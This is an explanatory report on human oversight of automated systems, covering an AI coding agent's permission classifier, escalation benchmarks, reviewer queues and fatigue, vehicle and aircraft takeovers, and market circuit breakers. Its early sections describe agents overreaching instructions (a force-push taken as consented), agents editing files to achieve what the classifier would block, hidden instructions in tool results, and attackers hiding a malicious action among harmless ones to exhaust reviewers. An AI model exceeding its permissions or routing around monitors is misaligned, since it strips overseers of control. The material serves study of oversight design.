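Counting failures requires neither such a list nor an honest self-assessment from the agent, which is useful because an agent's growing doubt may reveal little. Kaddour and colleagues asked for new confidence estimates at three points during each task and found that confidence usually fell as the work went on, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A count of failed tests at least measures the work itself. However, this method only works for failures that the software can detect, and it cannot prevent harm from the first mistake.

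### How auto mode decides, and when it gives up

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these triggers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March 2026, five months before the comparison with human testers. In the design described then, actions such as reading and searching files run without further checks. Edits inside the project folder, which are easy to undo, also skip these checks. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the second model, a classifier. When auto mode starts, it suspends broad permissions the user granted earlier, such as permission to run any Python program, so that the commands they covered also go to the classifier.

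The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter, instructed to block when in doubt, answers yes or no without reasoning. If it flags an action, the same model reasons step by step before deciding. The filter acts as an escalation threshold within the automated system, reserving the second review, which is slower and uses more compute, for the few actions that seem to need it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, for example by claiming the user had already agreed. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of web pages, because an attacker could hide instructions in them. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. Without the removed text, the classifier cannot determine whether an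 agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that name or invented it. Anthropic also tested a version that received only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Anthropic measured the false block rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

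| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower review removes nearly all the false blocks but lets more overreach through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For example, it wrongly treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

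*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used deliberately ambiguous tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. It found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%, largely because file edits bypass the classifier. This result does not give the miss rate in ordinary use, but it shows that an agent can sometimes edit a file to do what the classifier would have blocked as a command.

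When the classifier blocks an action, it sends the agent its reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach, without involving a person. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a user, it shuts down. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a guide on a personal website, the counts reset once the user approves an action.

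At a false block rate of 0.4%, the classifier would mistakenly block about four calls in 1,000, so twenty blocks in a session would usually mean that something else was wrong. Three mistaken blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely if they were independent, but they probably are not, because the classifier is likely to misunderstand an action again when the agent retries it. Both thresholds bring in a person only when the classifier repeatedly blocks the agent. If it wrongly approves a deletion, there is no block to count, and the deletion goes ahead without anyone being asked.

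### Whether models know when to ask

An agent can also decide when to involve a person, but models differ greatly in how readily they do so. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight language models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and let them act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the accuracy was about 53%, only slightly better than chance. Two other models were so cautious that the estimated accuracy at which they would escalate half the time was above 100%. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones.

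If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, a model should escalate when its accuracy is below 75%. Telling the models this cost ratio helped most when they also reasoned at length. GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 65% to 87%. Training a small model to work out the expected cost explicitly raised its share to 100%, even on a type of task it had not trained on, but the share fell to about 84% when the prompt left out the accuracy figure.

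*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests the decision in everyday tasks where nobody supplies such a figure. It has 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs that differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, or whether other people would see it. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes either moving an image to the Trash or deleting it permanently.

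Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and ten models answered each one five times. The models agreed with the majority label in 51% to 73% of cases. When two students agreed on a label, the third chose the same one 74% to 80% of the time, depending on the student.

Agreement with the students was a poor guide to judgment. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked for certain phrases and risky words. It agreed with the students 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The models responded in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of pairs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest agreement of the models, yet making a mistake more serious did not change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs that tested this.

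All the models became much less willing to act when the user had not requested the action. Irreversibility had a smaller effect, reducing how often they acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are rough because Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference.

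The most worrying result was that every model asked the user less often when carrying out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including that the tasks never mentioned permission. Still, an organisation that tests an agent by asking what it would do could greatly overestimate how often it will stop to ask.

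Models were far better at choosing between acting and asking when a written policy settled the question. Three of them chose correctly at least 97% of the time, and their few mistakes were unnecessary questions. An organisation that knows which actions need a person should therefore write that down, and preferably have the harness enforce it. A written policy helps less with a request like "clean up the PR", where it is unclear what the user meant.

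## When reviewers are few: queues, fatigue and how much to escalate

When a few reviewers share all the escalated cases, each extra case makes the others wait longer and may leave the reviewer less attentive to the next one. Beyond some point, escalating more cases lets more harm through. Anyone who sets an escalation threshold by weighing each case by itself is assuming that a reviewer is always free and equally alert.

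### How the wait grows

Suppose the benefits agency has one caseworker, who takes five minutes on average to review a case and can therefore review 12 an hour. The load, written ρ, is the number of cases that arrive each hour divided by the number the caseworker can review. If cases arrive at random, and most reviews are short but a few are long, the simplest formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

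wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × average review time

With nine cases an hour, the load is 75% and the average wait is 0.75 / 0.25 × 5, or 15 minutes. With 10.8 an hour, the load is 90% and the wait is 45 minutes. With 11.4 an hour, the wait is 95 minutes, so one extra case every 100 minutes more than doubles the wait. The caseworker still has idle moments when no cases arrive, but cannot save that time for the next rush. If 12 or more arrive each hour, the queue keeps growing.

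The wait also depends on how much review times vary. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use a more general formula to show that software can shorten the average review and still lengthen the queue. Suppose the agency's software starts to summarise each file. Reviews then take two minutes in 19 cases out of 20, but an hour in the other one because the summary contains a mistake. The average review time falls slightly, to 4.9 minutes, but with 10.8 cases an hour, the average wait rises from 45 minutes to 140.

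Reviewers can shorten the queue by checking less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model this is rational, because every minute spent on one case delays all the others. In the model, busy reviewers pass more of the machine's work unread and spend less time on the rest. Bartolucci and Vivo did not test this mathematical result on people, but it means that a long queue could lower the catch rate even among reviewers who are not tired.

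### Raising the threshold when the queue is long

Since each escalation delays other cases, the best threshold for escalating depends on how many are already waiting. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that can answer a question itself or escalate it to an expert. They prove that it should escalate when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the combined penalties for the review and the extra delay. Their experiments set the penalty at 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The best policy then never escalates an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, even with an empty queue. This cutoff falls as the queue grows, and when the queue reaches its limit of eight, the policy escalates nothing.

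These experiments used real questions and real model answers, but the queue was simulated and the experts were always right. The most useful finding is that if the system overestimates the accuracy of some kind of answer, it stops escalating that kind and never detects the mistakes. This happens because it gets feedback on an answer only after it escalates the question and an expert reviews it. Saketos and colleagues' method therefore assumes the lowest plausible accuracy until enough reviews have come back.

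Learning from reviews mattered most on medical exam questions, where the models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The system measured confidence by generating 20 answers and counting how many agreed. Even when all 20 agreed, the model Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated the level of agreement as the true chance of being right had 20 to 65 times the extra loss of the best method that learned from reviews, where extra loss is the amount lost beyond that of the best possible policy.

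A machine can also become less reliable while it is running, for instance when fraudsters change their methods. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a system that switches between a stable state and a "drift" state in which errors do more harm at the same risk score. Drift makes each review more valuable, but it also makes a long queue more likely, which is a reason to save reviewers' time. If the first effect is larger, the system should escalate more during drift, while still escalating less as the backlog grows.

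They simulated a content moderation service with ten posts a minute and five reviewers who never made mistakes.

| Rule for escalating | Average cost | Average queue | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Threshold depends on the backlog | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Threshold depends on the backlog and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the flexible rules. The average queue under the fixed threshold was 0.22 posts, so the five reviewers must have been idle most of the time, and a lower fixed threshold should have done better. The paper also gives the team's capacity as 7.5 posts a minute, but five reviewers at its stated speed of 1.2 posts a minute each can handle only six.

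A more reliable result is Wang and Rachev's proof that some systems have no workable threshold. An organisation first decides which cases are too risky to automate. If those cases arrive faster, on average, than its reviewers can handle them, either the queue grows forever or the system automates cases it shouldn't. The benefits agency was in this position when 25 large recoveries arrived each hour and its caseworker could decide 12. It can hire more caseworkers or create fewer recoveries, but adjusting the threshold will not help.

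Even where a flexible threshold works, it could lead an agency to treat two claimants with identical debts differently because one of the debts came up on a busy day.

### When more reviews stop less harm

Those two models assume that reviewers never make mistakes, however many cases they see. Suppose instead that an organisation's agents take 1,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful. Software ranks the actions by risk, and one reviewer works down the list from the top. The reviewer's average catch rate for the day falls as the number of actions they must review rises.

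| Actions reviewed | Harmful actions among them | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 (60%) | 90% | 10.8 |
| 200 | 18 (90%) | 70% | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 20 (100%) | 15% | 3 |

Going from 50 reviews to 200 shows the reviewer six more harmful actions, of which they catch 4.2. Because their catch rate falls, they also miss 2.4 more of the original 12, so the net gain is 1.8. Going from 200 to 1,000 adds only two harmful actions, of which the reviewer catches 0.3, while they miss 9.9 that a less tired reviewer would have stopped.

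Of these three options, 200 reviews stop the most harm, but they may not be the best choice. If a review costs £10, going from 50 to 200 reviews costs £1,500 and stops 1.8 more harmful actions, or about £830 for each one stopped. That is worthwhile if a harmful action typically costs £2,000, but not if it costs £200.

The result also depends on how well the risk scores rank the actions. If the scores were useless, 200 reviews would cover only four of the harmful actions and stop 2.8, slightly fewer than the 3 stopped by reviewing everything. Escalating fewer cases to protect reviewers' attention therefore works only if the software is good at picking out the dangerous ones.

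*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this trade-off for a coding agent. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the catch rate is 60% at the 45th review and 20% at the 65th.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that one person had labelled and a language model had scored for risk. With a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy escalated 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 39% through.

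These rates are a poor guide to everyday work. Turan chose difficult examples, and 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous, so a policy that escalated much less than 64% would have let many dangerous actions run unchecked. Where only one action in 50 is dangerous, the best rate is probably far lower. As Turan points out, the decline past the best rate follows from the assumed fatigue curve. It is not a finding about real people.

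The same simulation shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attacker needed about 100 before the attack had any chance. But selective escalation only delays the problem. With 250 harmless actions, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy.

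### Learning when a reviewer is tired

A system could vary its escalation rate according to how much work the reviewer has already done. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) trained such a system in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. It assigns each image to either the person or the machine to classify, based on the image and the number of cases the person has already handled. The training also keeps the person's share of the work within set limits. Late in a session, the system may keep a hard case that it would have passed to the person an hour earlier.

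The simulated reviewers improve briefly as they warm up, then decline along an S-shaped curve, and recover fully overnight. On four sets of images, including colon tissue and everyday photographs, the method was 0.9 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the best older one, averaged over different divisions of the work. In tests on the everyday photographs, where every method had trained on the fatigue pattern being tested, it led by less than a point when reviewers stayed sharp and by five points when they tired quickly.

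Zhang and colleagues based one of their checks on a fatigue curve measured in real reviewers, which Turan's simulation did not use. In a 1997 study, the share of cancers that radiologists found in mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The check applied this decline to simulated reviewers of the colon images, and Zhang and colleagues' method again did best.

The radiologists' decline is much gentler than the one Turan assumes, and the difference affects how much to escalate. If the reviewer in the invented example kept up a 66% catch rate for all 1,000 actions, reviewing everything would stop 13.2 harmful actions, more than the 12.6 stopped by reviewing 200. However, the radiologists read only 100 images, and approving an agent's commands may be more tedious. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. There is reasonably good evidence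 that people catch less as a session goes on, but nobody has yet measured the decline well enough to say when a software agent should stop escalating.

### The San Francisco power cut

The queueing formula assumes that cases arrive independently. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis needed help for the same reason at the same time. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm the safest choice. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and slow answers added to the congestion.

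Waymo describes remote help as advice that a car can reject, but during the power cut it often worked like a re-entry constraint whose default was to wait. At a city hearing in March 2026, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo product director said that slow responses had left some cars stationary at intersections. Unlike a benefits deduction, which can wait safely in a queue, a car waiting at a junction blocks the road. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of crews responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. It says over 1,500 taxis stalled, but this seems to be a count of stops, because Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages and only about 800 of its cars entered the affected area.

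Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that two months later about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. Invented request rates show how a team of that size can cope easily on a normal day and fail in a power cut. If each car asks for one minute of help an hour, 50 assistants are busy on average. If 800 cars in one city start asking five times an hour while the rest ask once, the work needs about 103 assistants, and the queue grows until the power returns or the cars stop asking.

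Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. More staff might not have been enough, since some of the taxis were blocking each other. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

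Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over, and brought them back to depots in waves. It has since begun giving cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes sense when hundreds of cars need the same confirmation, because one decision about the power cut can replace thousands about individual junctions. However, Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution, and it does not say in its account how often the remote workers' answers prevented a mistake. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company also said at the hearing that it can increase remote assistance as demand rises.

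### Setting a limit and testing it

Organisations can limit each reviewer's workload before an emergency. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend a maximum load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. They also suggest tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the machine. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. They give no figure for the limit, which would depend on the work.

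The benefits agency could calculate one limit from the queue and another from fatigue. If it wants an average wait of no more than 15 minutes, its caseworker can take nine cases an hour, or 72 in an eight-hour day. If tests show that the caseworker starts missing many more errors after 50 cases, the limit should be 50, even though there is time for more. The agency can then slow the software to match, releasing 50 recoveries for review on each of 20 working days instead of all 1,000 after one monthly run at 2 a.m. The deductions would start later, which would cost the agency a little money but would not harm the claimants.

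Slowing down is safer than raising the threshold because every case that needs a person still gets one, but it works only if the cases can wait. A moderation service cannot hold back a day's posts, and a taxi company has to stop sending cars into the affected area before they get stuck.

If reviewers have different strengths, the agency also has to decide who gets which cases. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best policy sets a penalty for using each reviewer's time and gives each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting that penalty. Suppose a senior caseworker gets 95% of lump-sum cases right and a junior one gets 85%, while on regular wages they get 96% and 94%. If the penalty is five points for the senior, whose time is limited, and zero for the junior, the senior should take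 the lump-sum cases and the junior the regular ones, even though the senior is better at both.

Reid and colleagues recommend checking whether a limit is low enough by planting cases with known errors among the real ones. The agency could insert fictitious debts at different points in the day and compare the catch rates. It would need many of them, because if a caseworker catches 28 of 40, the measured catch rate is 70% but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. The planted cases must also do no harm if someone approves them, and they count towards the caseworker's load.

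Frequent tests may also make reviewers more alert, as in the browser game where a third of the commands were threats. The measured catch rate would then be higher than the rate without tests. Reid and colleagues suggest a second method that avoids this problem. The agency can have someone review a sample of past decisions again, with plenty of time and information, and count the errors that the caseworker missed under the normal load.

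## Override and takeover: returning control of a running system to a person

When a person takes over a moving car or an aircraft in flight, control has to change hands while the system keeps running. A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres every second, and an aircraft falls if it stops flying. The designer therefore cannot pause the process until the person decides, the way a benefits deduction can be held while a caseworker reads the file.

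In an override, the person starts the change, as when a driver sees a mattress in the road and brakes before the software does. In a takeover request, the system requires a person to take control within a set time. A driver who overrides is already watching the road and has a reason to act, whereas one who receives a takeover request may be watching a film and learns only that the software is about to stop driving. A takeover request has a trigger, a reviewer and a default but no hold, so the outcome depends heavily on what the car does if nobody responds.

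### A takeover request on the motorway

A conditionally automated car drives itself in certain conditions but needs a driver who can take over. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets rules for one such system, automated lane keeping, on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier between opposing traffic. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h, and the version in force from January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. Treaty records from the United Nations (2020) list 57 parties to the regulation.

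The car must detect every situation in which the driver needs to take over. If the situation is known in advance, such as a planned motorway exit, the car must request the takeover early enough to stop before that point if the driver never responds. For roadworks, heavy rain or a load falling from a lorry, it makes the request as soon as it detects the problem. It does the same if part of the system fails, if the driver unbuckles the seat belt, or if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second.

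The car also checks whether the driver could respond. It must detect at least two signs of this from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. Without them it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds it makes a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep could therefore be asleep for 45 seconds before the request begins.

The table shows what happens next if the driver does nothing and the car keeps its speed until it starts to brake.

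| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered from 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and turns off any film on its own screen | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the warning and adds a physical signal, such as vibration | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Switches on the hazard lights and begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre | 361 m |
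| About 19 seconds | Comes to a stop, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

By default, the car performs the minimal-risk manoeuvre. It slows, normally no harder than the table shows, and stops in the safest place it can reach. This may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes by itself; otherwise it is the current lane. The manoeuvre may begin at once after a severe failure. Once stopped, the car cannot move off until somebody drives it, and the driver must restart the engine before turning the system back on.

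Until the driver takes over, the software keeps driving and must still brake for obstacles. The driver can end the takeover request by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel also works, but only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors.

### Why hands are faster than understanding

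Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds reported in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and drivers generally took longer when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues think this is partly a matter of motivation, since drivers in no hurry will adjust the seat and check the mirrors first.

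Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time. Regulation 157 requires the car to turn off its own screen, but a film on the driver's phone will keep playing. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they had to take over in an experiment. Many of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, so their averages probably underestimate how long a driver would take after months without a takeover request.

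Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and average response times hide them. The averages also leave out people who never responded. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. If one driver in 1,000 failed to respond within ten seconds, a fleet that makes a million takeover requests a year would have 1,000 cases in which a car had to stop itself on a motorway.

The studies measured how long drivers took to first brake, steer or press a button, whether or not that was the right response. Some found that drivers with little time responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or swerving hard. A driver can grab the wheel on the warning alone, but has to look in several places to learn why the software can't continue or that a van is closing fast in the next lane. One glance shows where the van is but not how fast it is going. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite judged anything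 under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered ten seconds adequate.

After a takeover, the driver is in control and may be held responsible for what happens next. An eye-tracking camera can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road, but not that the driver has understood what is there.

### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same delay in industrial plants. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. They needed this time to predict how the process would behave and plan how to handle it, which they couldn't do from a single reading. An operator suddenly called back by an alarm has no such predictions or plans, so any quick decision will rest on very little information.

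Bainbridge's main argument is about the work that automation leaves to people. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up monitoring the machine and dealing with its breakdowns. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively monitor a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

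Handling a breakdown takes more skill than ordinary running, but the operator has been losing skill since the machine took over. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly in a few steps. An operator who is out of practice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and then cannot tell whether the fault or their own handling is causing the swings.

The loss of manual skill may not show for years. Bainbridge observed that the people supervising the automated plants of the time had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. The paper suggests a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impossible, practice on a simulator. But nobody can program a simulator with a fault that nobody has thought of. For extreme situations, Bainbridge therefore recommends training people in general problem-solving strategies rather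 than specific responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. The argument applies to some systems more than others. Bainbridge acknowledges that operators who deal with alarms every day keep their skills. Skill loss is worst where the machine almost never needs help, which is also where a manager can most easily believe that a person standing by makes the system safe.

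### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes on an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot could not work without reliable airspeed readings, so it disconnected. Four minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, and all 228 people on board died.

A car under Regulation 157 keeps driving while it warns the driver, but this autopilot sounded its alarm as it disconnected. At the same moment, the flight computers switched to a mode with fewer protections, which no longer prevented a pilot from raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalled. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The captain was resting, and one of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. Valid speed readings returned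 within about a minute of the disconnection, but the final report by the BEA, the French accident investigators, concluded that the crew never recognised the stall.

The cockpit gave the crew contradictory signals. A stall warning sounded for nearly a minute, then stopped because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data as invalid. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the data became valid and the warning started again. Guidance bars on the main display disappeared and came back several times, and at times they indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. Bainbridge had argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. In this case an alarm made the failure obvious, but the system's new state was unclear.

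The rest of Bainbridge's argument also fits the accident closely. The BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or to handle unreliable speed readings there. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and had to work out what was happening from displays that made little sense.

Other crews had lost their airspeed readings on Airbuses similar to Flight 447's and flown on safely, so the accident does not show that people can never manage such a handover. Those crews mostly had to hold a suitable nose angle and engine power until the readings returned, and the instruments for both still worked on Flight 447. In principle, a computer could have held the aircraft steady for that minute while the pilots read their displays.

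### Who has priority when person and machine disagree

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with a crew of two collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. Each carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which communicates with the unit in the other aircraft so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

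A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone that night, with part of his equipment down for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller did not know this and repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's crew followed his instruction and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing everyone on board.

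Either source of instructions would probably have kept the aircraft apart on its own. The Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended if both crews had followed TCAS, and it would have passed beneath a level Boeing if there had been only the controller. The crash came from combining the two, and the German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even when it conflicts with a controller's, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

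TCAS gets priority because it gives both crews compatible instructions at the same moment, whereas a controller speaks to one crew at a time. The rule does not assume that machines are generally better than controllers. The two crews had 36 seconds between the TCAS instructions and the collision, which was too little time to debate which instruction to follow. Everyone involved therefore has to know the order of priority beforehand.

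Regulation 157 has more detailed rules on whether the driver or the car takes priority. A driver can normally override the car by braking harder than it is braking, or by steering with enough force to rule out an accidental nudge. But the car may weaken or block any input that it calculates is about to cause a collision. If it is already making an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay giving up control until the danger has passed. These exceptions cover cases such as a driver who is startled by a warning and wrenches the wheel towards another vehicle.

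Designs that give a car priority over its driver assume that the car's sensors are right. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Pilots could switch that software off, but Boeing had left it out of the manual, and the first crew did not know it existed. Giving a machine priority is therefore much safer if the machine checks one sensor against another and the person knows what it can do and how to disconnect it.

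### When the machine should retreat by itself

Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap. Otherwise, a person can shut it down if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. If a failure does its damage within seconds, the response has to be automatic. Bainbridge thought a process should not be built at all if a reliable automatic response is impossible and the potential harm is unacceptable.

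Whether an automated car should stop by itself or first ask the driver to take over depends on where it can stop. Suppose, using invented figures, that one takeover in 2,000 ends in a crash because the driver reacts badly. If a stop on the hard shoulder causes a crash one time in 20,000, the car should pull over by itself and let the driver take the wheel once it is stationary. If it can only stop in a lane of moving traffic, and one such stop in 500 causes a crash, it should try the driver first. This may be why Regulation 157 allows speeds above 60 km/h only for cars that can change lanes during a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The manoeuvre protects people when the driver does not respond, but not when the driver responds in two seconds and swerves.

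In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Autocrypt's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a company that sells vehicle security, explains that the rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user", a person who can take over the driving, from those that do not. If there is no fallback user, or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state. A driverless car may get advice from a remote worker, but it does all the driving.

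The quality of the stop matters even more when there is no fallback user to take over. But one passage in the draft guidance on the rules implied that driverless features could meet a lower standard. SAE, the engineering body that defined the levels of driving automation, proposed a correction in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Its wording would require features with and without a fallback user to aim to stop in a safe location and to obey traffic rules while doing so.

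The new rules set fewer fixed tests than older vehicle regulations. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* regulation, they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, on monitoring of cars in use, and on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough. This lets the rules cover many kinds of vehicle, but it leaves more to the judgment of whoever assesses the safety case. Regulation No. 185, the version meant for international approval, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) announced on 30 July that it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries and organisations object within six months.

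The European Union has allowed driverless vehicles for certain uses since 2022, but only up to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts this limit for cars that park themselves in car parks at no more than 30 km/h. When such a car detects damage or misuse, it must go straight to its safe stopped state without first asking anyone to take over. Stopping at that speed does little more than block an aisle. A person may then switch the car to manual and drive it away.

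## Automatic stops that only a person can lift

An automatic stop halts a process when a measurement crosses a set limit. The process restarts only when a person allows it or a fixed wait ends. Many processes can halt this way, though a car on a motorway has to keep moving while control changes hands. Unlike an approval gate, which checks one action at a time, a stop can respond to a pattern across many actions and halt all of them, including those that looked harmless. A small example is a rule that returns a coding agent to human approval after repeated blocks.

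Suppose the benefits agency has a caseworker recheck a random 100 of the software's recoveries every month, and the software stops issuing new letters and deductions if six or more are wrong. The agency keeps paying benefits, hearing appeals and issuing refunds, because freezing those would punish claimants for a fault in debt collection. Only the head of claims may restart the software, and only after somebody has found the cause and the repaired version has handled the failed cases correctly. The team that runs the software may not restart it, because the team has recovery targets to meet.

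The limit of six is a compromise between avoiding false stops and catching a rise in errors quickly. Software with its usual error rate of 3% would reach the limit by chance in about 8% of months, or roughly once a year. If the error rate jumped to 8%, the first monthly check would trigger the stop 82% of the time. With a limit of eleven, false stops would almost disappear, but the chance of catching the jump in the first month would fall to 18%.

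### How stock markets halt

American exchanges adopted market-wide halts, known as circuit breakers, after the crash of October 1987. They now take effect when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
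| 20% | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

Nobody can trade shares during a halt, but investors can still place and cancel orders. The exchanges then reopen with an auction, which sets one price from all the orders they have collected.

Individual shares have their own price bands. Shares in most large companies cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. For most smaller companies, the band is 10%. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. If the reopening auction cannot match buyers and sellers within set limits, the exchange extends the pause and widens the limits.

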